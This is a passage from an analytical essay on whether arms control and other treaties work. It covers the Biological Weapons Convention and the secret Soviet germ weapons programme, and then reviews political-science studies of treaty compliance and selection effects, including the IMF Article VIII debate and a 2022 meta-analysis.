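A germ weapons programme can be hidden inside a vaccine factory, so breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention are harder to detect than breaches of the Helsinki rule on military exercises, which involve tens of thousands of troops. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 while it was expanding its own programme into the largest in history, and other governments had no firm proof until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Most states have never built germ weapons, but whether the Convention deserves any credit for that is harder to establish than the Soviet breach.

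### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Diplomats first outlawed germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. They were mainly concerned with poison gas, and added "bacteriological methods of warfare" at the suggestion of the Polish delegate. The Protocol banned only the use of such weapons, so states could still develop and store them. Many signatories also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the Protocol in effect a promise not to use them first, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes.

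In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country still adhered to the Protocol but was "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack on the aggressor's own soil. The threat was compatible with the Protocol, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders considered the speech a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons.

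Japan had signed but not ratified the Protocol when it attacked China with germ weapons during the Second World War. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) reports that almost all the known victims of germ warfare died in these attacks, most of them civilians. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that by 1969 the US armed forces had approved seven agents as weapons, and plants such as Pine Bluff in Arkansas could produce 650 tons a month.

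President Nixon ended this programme on 25 November 1969 after a policy review described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview*. He asked for nothing in return. Three months later he renounced toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing biological and chemical weapons together for years, and CISSM's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019) explains the American policy partly as a way to separate the two issues. British officials also wanted to deal with biological weapons first, according to Cross (2021). The parties promised in Article IX of the Convention to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another two decades.

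Neither superpower wanted inspectors enough to hold out for them. The Soviet Union had rejected intrusive inspection in one negotiation after another, and although Britain drafted the Convention, the Soviet Union finalised it. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it gave up nothing more by signing. Inspectors would have needed access to drug companies and defence laboratories, and even then they might not have been able to tell whether what they saw was illegal.

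### A test of purpose

Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins in war. It bans the germs and toxins themselves if they have no peaceful justification, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Because this test doesn't rely on a list of banned agents, it doesn't go out of date. If a laboratory engineers a new strain for a weapon in 2030, that strain will be illegal without an amendment to the treaty.

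The drawback is that a breach depends on intention. Scientists trying to protect soldiers against anthrax need a virulent strain to test their vaccine, animals to expose to it, and a way of turning it into a fine mist, because an attacker would probably spread it through the air. Scientists developing an anthrax weapon need all of this too. The two projects start to look different only when somebody grows far more anthrax than experiments require, or loads it into a weapon. Article I also bans development without mentioning research, so it is unclear how early in a programme the ban applies.

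Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025) that intelligence agencies are mostly unable to detect small covert programmes. A large military programme leaves traces such as special units, exercises and manuals, but laboratory work on weapons looks almost the same as civilian science. Their example is Taiwan. There are many reports that it had, or may have had, a germ weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, but none gives details, even though researchers know a good deal about Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, which was just as secret.

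Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated other countries' biological weapons. During the Second World War the Allies thought Germany's were more advanced than they were, and seem to have had no idea how large Japan's programme was.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government secretly ordered work on germ weapons in 1928. For the next four decades its scientists used naturally occurring diseases such as anthrax and plague, and tried to make them deadlier by exposing them to chemicals or radiation and breeding the most useful mutants. At about the time Nixon was closing the American programme, the Soviet leadership decided to start a much larger second programme based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971.

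In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian biotechnology agency. Davis, who had worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, with about 15,000 more in the defence ministry's own institutes. Real civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. Some sites were workshops and garages that did not handle germs. A background paper from the University of Bradford gives a range of 25,000 to 60,000 people, and notes that the programme was so compartmentalised that some of these people may not have known what they were working on.

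Davis estimates that at least nine sites could each make hundreds of tons of agent. Soviet planners meant to produce most of it in a rush if war was approaching. They assigned tularemia, a bacterial infection, to the battlefield, anthrax to rear areas, and smallpox and plague to enemy cities. Scientists bred strains that resisted antibiotics, and Davis writes that plague warheads for intercontinental missiles were available before 1985. The evidence for the size of the programme is much stronger than the evidence for the war plans. There is so little information about military doctrine that Cross and Carus question whether the Soviet armed forces had one for using germs in battle.

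The Convention does seem to have influenced the design of the Soviet programme, by leading the Soviets to make it harder to detect. Biopreparat's main purpose was to hide work that had previously taken place only in defence ministry institutes. Its leaders expected arms control to intrude further on states' territory, so they also worked on small, mobile plants that inspectors could not find.

### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and Yeltsin's admission

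In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people within weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, and in 1980 they asked the Soviet government for an explanation. It again blamed meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

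The matter stayed open until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were able to visit the city. They worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979 and published the results in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that infected meat couldn't explain.

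Outsiders therefore needed 15 years and access to the city to settle the cause of an accident that had killed dozens of people. The United States could have complained to the Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

People from inside the programme provided the decisive evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989. A joint British and American team secretly visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992. That year Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the Convention, and he ordered it to stop.

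Pasechnik defected 14 years after the Convention took effect. One case can't establish the odds, but a 14-year wait would correspond to a yearly chance of discovery of about 7 per cent. That is below the detection threshold in the earlier worked example for the Outer Space Treaty.

Russian officials returned to denial under President Putin and now describe the Soviet programme as purely defensive. The military institutes remain closed to outsiders. Zilinskas believes that parts of the old programme continue and that Russia may build a new one. He cites this secrecy and a public promise by Putin to develop weapons based on "genetics", though neither proves that a programme exists. In an April 2025 report, the US government stated that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. It also judged that Iran still intends to research germ weapons, and it raised concerns about China's activities.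 China says that it has never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

### Why Moscow signed and cheated

Every explanation of Soviet motives is a reconstruction, because Soviet papers on the decision are still classified and the officers who ran the programme have either kept silent or denied it. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat staff, whose clearances were too low for them to learn why the leadership acted.

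One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. According to Davis, they did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its germ weapons, and regarded the Convention as "a worthless piece of paper". The US Army continued to study dangerous diseases at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of its weapons research, to defend against them. Article I allowed this, but Soviet leaders could have seen it as a disguised weapons programme, which might have sustained their suspicion. Inspections would have let the United States prove it was complying and made it harder for the Soviet Union to cheat.

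Zilinskas gives more attention to Soviet scientists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country found it useful to "play the military card". The most influential, Yuri Ovchinnikov, vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, also saw a way around arms control treaties. He proposed using microbes to make substitutes for ordinary chemical weapons and hiding the production in the drug industry. On this account, fear of the Americans may have been partly an argument for funding. Cross and Carus describe similar advocates in Britain, Japan, South Africa and the United States, who often had only a vague idea of what germ weapons would be for.

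None of this explains why the Soviet Union signed, but it had little to lose by signing. Refusal would have embarrassed a government that presented itself as a champion of disarmament, and signing did not interfere with its plans because the treaty had no inspections. If Zilinskas's dates are right, Soviet leaders had already approved the new programme when they signed in April 1972. The selection problem therefore works in the other direction too, since a treaty without inspections attracts states that already intend to break it.

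If fear was the main motive, inspections might have helped to prevent the expansion. They would have done less to restrain ambitious scientists, except by making the work harder to hide. The available evidence is too thin to show whether fear or ambition mattered more.

### Counting programmes in other states

Seth Carus, an emeritus professor at the US National Defense University, reviewed the public evidence on germ weapons programmes from 1915 to 2015. He found 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had one. The number active at once ranged from none in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990, fifteen years after the Convention entered into force. Cross and Carus's 2025 article puts the peak at ten, in the late 1970s.

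If the number of programmes peaked in 1990, they may still have been spreading throughout the Convention's first fifteen years, but if it peaked in the late 1970s, the decline began soon after the Convention took effect in 1975. Either way, the peak came after the Convention was in force.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reproduces a shorter list from two standard histories. It lists these states as having programmes in selected years:

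| Year | States with an active programme |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Britain, Canada, France, Soviet Union, United States, possibly Poland |
| 1965 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United States |
| 1973 | Soviet Union |
| 1980 | Iraq, Soviet Union |
| 1990 | Iraq, South Africa, Soviet Union |
| 1995 | None |

Most of the decline in biological weapons programmes came before the Convention took effect. Britain had ended its programme by the end of the 1950s, and Canada and the United States ended theirs in 1969. France stopped in 1972, though it did not join the Convention until 1984. The later programmes ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, Iraq lost a war and apartheid fell in South Africa, and the Convention caused none of these events.

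Neither list separates parties from non-parties. Cross and Carus say Egypt and Israel have been credibly accused on the basis of old reports, but neither had joined by 1990, so a programme there would not have broken the Convention. The count for recent years could also still rise, because most programmes were small and researchers identified many of them only after they had ended.

Suspicions are often wrong as well. According to a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, 44 states have been suspected of having a biological weapons programme. Of these, 18 probably never had one and three only considered it. The other 23 had or probably had a programme, but most had given it up by the time they signed the Convention. Because of this selection problem, the counts can't show how many programmes the Convention prevented, though they do show that it failed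 to stop some determined governments.

#### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not yet a full party when it built its weapons. By its own account, it had begun work by 1974. In 1988 it set up a factory at Al-Hakam, which it finished quickly by taking equipment from civilian plants, including vaccine plants. Davis reports that Iraq made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,250 litres of anthrax spores. Iraq said that by the end of 1990 it had 25 missiles with germ or toxin warheads ready for use.

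After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council sent inspectors with far greater powers than an ordinary treaty would give them. Iraq still withheld its main disclosure until 1995, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. UN inspectors believed it had deliberately preserved its ability to make germ weapons in the meantime. Iraq's case shows that intrusive inspection can uncover a programme, but a determined government can delay discovery for years.

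South Africa became a party to the convention in 1975 and started Project Coast in 1981. According to the University of Bradford, the programme concentrated on poisons for assassinating the state's enemies at home and abroad. A project like this needs little space and few staff, so even good inspectors might well miss it. It also doesn't need weapons of the kind that armies tend to find useless.

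### Taboo or poor weapon

The Convention's defenders point to how little biological weapons have spread or been used since 1975. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on meetings about the Convention since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that many had feared germ weapons would become widespread but they did not, and that the Convention had "a major part to play in this success". *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, most of them before the Convention. The known or alleged military cases since 1975 have been small, such as those in Rhodesia and South Africa listed in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*.

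Defenders also point to secrecy, since a government that hides a weapon and denies having it at least expects other states to condemn it. Only Egypt and the United States have publicly admitted having germ weapons while their programmes were active, whereas nuclear-armed states often parade their missiles.

But the secrecy began well before the Convention. In *Biological Weapons*, a presentation to a meeting in Geneva, Carus (2018) noted that all programmes were highly secret even when they were legal, which suggested to him that a strong taboo already existed. The embarrassment Voroshilov caused Soviet leaders in 1938 fits this pattern. The Convention wrote the existing taboo into law and may have strengthened it.

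Cross and Carus think that low military value explains the small number of biological weapons programmes better than any taboo does. If the weapons were effective in battle, they argue, armies would have used them more often, and Japan is the only state to have done so on a large scale. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. States readily ban weapons that seem useless to them, especially if they gain diplomatic credit for it. Cross and Carus add that challenges to the norm have grown in recent years without a corresponding rise in the number of programmes, so the norm can't be the main reason the number is low.

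This argument is strong for most states, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union invested so much in its programme, which Cross and Carus treat as an anomaly. Davis also disputes the premise. He writes that Nixon's announcement left the false impression that the American programme had failed to make usable weapons. If many programmes go undetected for years, a recent rise in their number might also not be visible yet.

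The military value of germ weapons also depends partly on the norm against them. A state that has to hide its germ weapons can't openly threaten an enemy with them, and it can't easily train large numbers of troops to use them. Cross and Carus themselves point out that secret weapons are useless for political signalling. The ban may therefore have helped make germ weapons unattractive even to governments that consider only their own interests.

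Most governments never wanted germ weapons, probably because the weapons had little military value. Those that did want them kept their programmes secret and mostly small, plausibly because of the taboo and the Convention together. How much the Convention added to the older taboo is hard to say, because we cannot observe how states would have behaved under the Geneva Protocol alone.

### The charge of false assurance

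Davis argues that the American renunciation and the Convention caused Western governments "to go to sleep". Specialists retired or moved to other jobs, agencies closed intelligence desks and governments cut budgets. In 1979, even after the deaths in Sverdlovsk, a senior British official described the threat from germ weapons as "nebulous". Experts in the British and American governments didn't persuade their leaders of the danger until 1989–91. According to Cross and Carus, a former head of the US National Intelligence Council later called the misjudgement of the Soviet programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

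This is good evidence that Western governments relaxed too much, but less clear evidence that the Convention was the reason. The United States had renounced its biological weapons more than two years before signing, so it did not disarm out of trust in the Convention. Davis also blames "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of an explosion matters. Governments that thought this way would probably have neglected germ weapons even without a treaty. Davis was also one of the specialists whose warnings had gone unheeded, so he had reason to judge the policy harshly.

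Like the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the Convention gave other governments a better basis for responding to a breach it had failed to prevent. Without it, the huge programme that Pasechnik revealed would have been legal under the Geneva Protocol. Britain and the United States could still have protested, but they could not have accused Moscow of breaking its word, and Yeltsin would have had no violation to admit.

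The Convention probably contributed to Western complacency without being its main cause. That complacency could have had terrible consequences, but it did not, because the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war with the West.

### Attempts to repair it

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion, and they expanded this system in 1991. Each government's report should cover its high-security laboratories, defensive research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, as well as any weapons programme it has had since 1946. Reporting is politically rather than legally binding. In most years fewer than half of the parties filed a report, and the share rose to a little over half only in the 2020s. Nobody routinely checks the reports, so a government with a secret programme can leave it out.

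In the 1990s negotiators began work on a legally binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the United States rejected the draft that year partly because it thought the protocol would create a false perception that an international body could verify whether a state had a germ weapons programme. American negotiators also worried that a list of dangerous germs might encourage states to work on unlisted ones. Developing countries complained that export controls discriminated against them.

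The American objection was that weak inspections, like a treaty with none, would give false assurance. Iraq's long evasion of much stronger inspections gives this some support. But visits can be useful without being certain to catch cheating. Biopreparat's sites did so little civilian work that their directors would have had a lot to explain to regular visitors. Small projects such as South Africa's would have been much easier to hide. The protocol would probably have made large programmes riskier but done little about small ones.

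Talks on verification did not properly resume until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group's seven topics include verification, scientific advice and help for developing countries. It works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and scheduled further sessions for 2026.

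By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks. This figure overstates how close they were, because no part is settled until the whole report is agreed. At the start of that session, some delegations also refused to confirm wording they had accepted informally. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked them what the point of sending people to the informal talks had been.

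Some of the oldest disputes remain. American delegates questioned references to "legally binding" verification. Iran and Russia had raised objections in several sessions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls as deeply contested, because some states want easier access to biological materials and technology while others insist on their right to refuse exports. Meyer also warned that science was moving faster than the negotiations, and mentioned recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses not seen before in nature.

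Even if delegates agreed to the full draft, it would not bring inspections. It would set up one body to advise on science and another to organise assistance, but leave verification for a new working group to discuss further. Delegates had not yet agreed whether that group could consider legally binding measures.

The working group's final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the group is to report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic in August but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reports that some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether another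 forum would be better. The obvious candidate, he writes, is the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It covers only the use of such weapons, but its parties could at least discuss how to investigate alleged attacks.

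## What studies of many treaties find

For each of the four agreements, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In the Helsinki case, for example, too much else changed in the 1980s to isolate the Final Act's effect. Famous agreements like these may also differ from most others.

Political scientists have therefore compared many states or many treaties. If states that join a treaty behave differently from similar states that stay out, the difference is an estimate of the treaty's average effect. Comparing treaties can also show whether those with penalties work better than those without. Similar cases are hard to find, because governments choose which treaties to join and negotiators choose what to put in them.

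### Why states usually comply

In the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded that states generally keep their agreements, for reasons that have little to do with the threat of punishment. The best known were two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. They thought breaches usually happened because a treaty was ambiguous, a government lacked the capacity to carry it out, or economic and social conditions had changed, and were seldom acts of deliberate defiance. They recommended technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and more openness about what each party was doing. They thought sanctions worked mainly against weak countries and could set off rounds of retaliation. If they were right, the lack of penalties does little to weaken declaratory agreements.

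Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the explanation. They imagined a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the rules were easy.

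They therefore wanted to know a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated this with a model of two states that each charge a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other restores its tariff for a set number of periods. The threat of two such periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Similarly, in the model of the orbital weapons ban, a larger gain from cheating raised the detection threshold.

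Cold War arms treaties fit this argument. The first agreement from the SALT talks froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was not building any. SALT II required some cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues similarly wrote that most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts those chemicals.

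The nuclear and conventional arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for them to explain. START, for example, cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent without setting penalties. They replied that the Soviet political system had changed so much that past Soviet behaviour no longer indicated what the country would have done without a treaty. This is plausible, since Gorbachev's arrival also explains most of the progress on military inspections at Stockholm. But it makes their theory harder to refute, because any deep agreement without penalties could reflect a change in what the parties wanted.

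The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, is evidence against the claim that breaches are mostly accidental. It let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers displaced closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. Ambiguous wording or a lack of capacity can hardly explain this. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew of or suspected, so more openness would have helped only if someone had been willing to react.

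#### The correlation of 0.74

Chayes and Chayes pointed out that states seldom punish one another for breaking treaties. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replied that this doesn't show whether enforcement matters. Punishment is rare when enforcement is irrelevant, but it is also rare when enforcement is highly effective, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

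Downs and two colleagues looked for penalties in the texts of fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration. Five referred to "appropriate action" or something similarly vague. Only ten specified a sanction, a fine or enforcement through national law.

They then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger penalties. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.55, so differences in enforcement go with a little over half of the variation in depth.

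The weak point is their measure of depth, which Downs himself called "admittedly crude". They compared the situation when states signed with later published accounts of the agreement's impact, and scored the change. This assumes that nothing would have changed without the agreement. If pollution was already falling, the method credits the agreement with the trend, the mistake Downs and colleagues had warned against in the case of the Montreal Protocol.

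The correlation also doesn't show whether penalties caused the larger changes. States that were ready to make large changes may have been more willing to accept penalties. Downs also acknowledged that governments may insist on penalties in demanding agreements because they wrongly believe penalties are necessary. The correlation is therefore better evidence of what negotiators think they need than of whether penalties work.

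#### Breaches that hide an effect

*How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) describes a later example of easy compliance, the Kyoto Protocol. This climate treaty measured cuts in emissions from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. By the time Russia ratified it, Russian emissions had already fallen far below the 1990 level for reasons unrelated to the climate.

Meyer was more concerned about the opposite error, treating breaches as proof that a treaty has failed. For example, a new democratic government may join a human rights treaty because it expects a less liberal successor to fall short and wants that successor to face pressure to improve. Some breaches are also attempts to influence how a vague rule is interpreted. This is a fair warning to critics of declaratory agreements, though it doesn't show how often breaches hide real improvements.

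### The IMF's rule on currency restrictions

The best-documented dispute over selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s treaty. Members that accept the article promise, among other things, not to restrict current payments abroad, for instance by limiting importers' access to foreign currency. Acceptance is voluntary, and a state can't formally withdraw it. The IMF doesn't directly reward states for accepting or punish them for declining, so the article resembles a declaratory agreement in some respects.

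Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments keep such promises to protect their reputations. The data covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, against 76 per cent for the others. But that 50-point gap combines two things:

$$\underbrace{E[Y_1\mid \text{in}]-E[Y_0\mid \text{out}]}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0\mid \text{in}]}_{\text{effect}}+\underbrace{E[Y_0\mid \text{in}]-E[Y_0\mid \text{out}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

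Here Y₁ is how often a state restricts payments if it has accepted the rule, and Y₀ is how often it does so if it has not. "In" refers to the states that accepted and "out" to those that did not. Suppose the states that accepted would have restricted payments in 40 per cent of years without the rule. The rule would then account for 14 points of the gap and selection for the other 36. But nobody can observe how those states would have behaved if they had not accepted.

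Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and use of IMF loans, and estimated that accepting the rule made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

#### Von Stein's objection

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared studies of this sort to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, a comparison of their health with everyone else's says little about the drug. The states that accepted Article VIII had also chosen to do so, and they had begun to change beforehand. Among states that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before acceptance. During those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already accepted.

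The IMF's practice explains much of this. Its officials first urged governments to lift their restrictions, and usually pressed them to accept the legal commitment only after they had largely done so.

Adjusting for growth and loans doesn't account for unmeasured differences between states, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that estimates acceptance of the rule and restrictions on payments together, allowing unmeasured influences to affect both. The unmeasured influences that made states more likely to accept the rule also made them less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, acceptance reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

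Von Stein concluded that the rule mainly screened out governments that didn't mean to comply, because qualifying took enough effort to put them off. Markets could therefore infer something about a government's intentions from its acceptance, even if accepting the rule did not change those intentions. Political scientists make a similar argument about ratification. According to Simmons, Lisa Martin found that American presidents typically use treaties for their most valuable agreements and argued that the extra effort reassures other countries, since executive agreements are easier to conclude. Signing alone often takes little effort, and Uppsala University (2026) describes it as a public signal often aimed at an international audience. A declaration that needs only a signature therefore does little to distinguish states that intend to comply from those that don't, and little to constrain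 either group.

#### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that sincerely means to comply may still be tempted to break its promise in a crisis, and will try harder to keep it if its reputation is at stake. They also thought that states might lift restrictions before accepting the rule because they planned to accept it, in which case the earlier improvement is part of the rule's effect.

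Simmons and Hopkins also had statistical objections. Von Stein's model included a variable that was always zero for states that had not accepted the rule, which made its estimates unreliable. The model also differed from the original study in several other ways, including how it accounted for the time since a state's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins kept those changes but removed the correction for selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore came from technical choices unrelated to selection.

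They then tried matching. They divided the data into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country accepted the rule in the fifth year. For each, they looked for a period in which a country did not accept the rule but seemed about as likely to, and had imposed restrictions just as often over the first four years. They also checked that the pairs were similar on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

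| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 50 |
| Simmons, 2000 | Up to 27 |
| von Stein, first year after lifting restrictions | 13 |
| von Stein, later years | Close to 0 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year of acceptance | 17.7 (95% interval −0.7 to 35.6) |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year after acceptance | 24.2 (95% interval 3.9 to 43.1) |

The matched estimates are close to Simmons's original one, but their intervals are wide, and the method leaves out about a third of the countries that accepted. The remaining countries had barely changed beforehand. In one typical matched sample, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent over the four years before acceptance. The estimates therefore apply mostly to countries that still had restrictions to lift.

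The entry condition creates a further problem, because the IMF generally did not let a country accept the rule while it was restricting payments. If two countries had the same record up to the previous year and only one then accepted, that country would usually have had to lift its restrictions at once. The improvement is an effect of the rule if the country lifted them in order to qualify, but it is selection if the country had already decided to lift them. Matching on earlier years can't distinguish between these explanations.

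Both sides found some effect soon after acceptance, but they disagree about its size and how long it lasted. But Article VIII involves more than a promise, because the IMF consults its members every year and expects them to change their policies before they accept it. Investors may also react if a government breaks its commitment. A declaration that required no prior changes and drew less scrutiny would probably have less effect.

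### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are closer to declaratory agreements, because most rely on reports and criticism and set no penalties. Research on them found that states that had joined were more likely than others to abuse human rights, a result Washington Monthly called one of the "weirder findings" in political science.

Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, examined whether selection could explain this. Lupu estimated governments' preferences about treaties by adapting a method that places US legislators on a scale according to their votes, then compared members of each treaty with non-members that had been about as likely to join. Lupu found that the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but that neither the Convention against Torture nor the main treaty on civil and political rights had a notable effect. This may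 be because discriminatory laws are public, whereas torture usually happens in secret.

Averages may also hide effects in particular countries. Simmons found, as Meyer recounts, that ratifying human rights treaties can improve a state's practices where citizens are organised and courts are independent. This fits the political scientist Xinyuan Dai's theory, described in Simmons's review, that treaty bodies tell voters what their government has done and so help them punish it. The Soviet Union had organised monitors after 1975 but no independent courts or competitive elections.

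Most of these studies compare states that have ratified a treaty with states that have not, so they can miss a treaty's influence on states that adopt its norm without ratifying it. If a treaty leads both groups to improve equally, the comparison will show no effect.

### The 2022 synthesis

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to combine all the statistical research on treaties. They searched 11 databases and sifted 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

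Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the pooled results, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security showed no measurable effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, singles out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty associated with the most harmful effects, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. Lupu's findings about selection are a reason to be cautious about blaming the convention itself.

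They also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, did better than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. According to the published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team planned the comparisons by policy field and by enforcement before seeing the results.

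Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement. This would count heavily against declaratory agreements, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Negotiators choose whether to include penalties, so treaties that have them may differ in other ways, such as dealing with subjects on which governments were already willing to act. This selection problem differs from the one in the IMF dispute, which concerned states' choice of which treaties to join.

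Another limitation is that the pooled results show how clearly studies detected an effect, not how much behaviour changed. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of statistical uncertainty. A small effect in a huge dataset can therefore have a larger Z-statistic than a big effect in a small one. A pooled result near zero also doesn't prove that a treaty did nothing, especially when there are few good studies of it.

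#### Effects at the time of signing

More encouragingly for declaratory agreements, studies found much larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signature than from its ratification. Hoffman's team reports no effect when measuring from entry into force. The team infers that treaties work mainly through the social pressure and shared norms that negotiations and signing ceremonies activate, and less through legal obligation. If so, political declarations might provide much of the benefit of a treaty, since governments also negotiate and sign them in public.

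However, selection could produce the same pattern. If governments sign when they have already begun to change, as many did with Article VIII, the largest improvement will appear around the signature even if the treaty had no effect. *Before Ratification* argues for a third explanation, that a government may change its policies early to benefit influential groups in a partner country and so persuade that country to ratify. In that case the treaty does cause the change, but through the prospect of a binding deal, which a declaration would not offer. The timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

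### Why security promises are hard to measure

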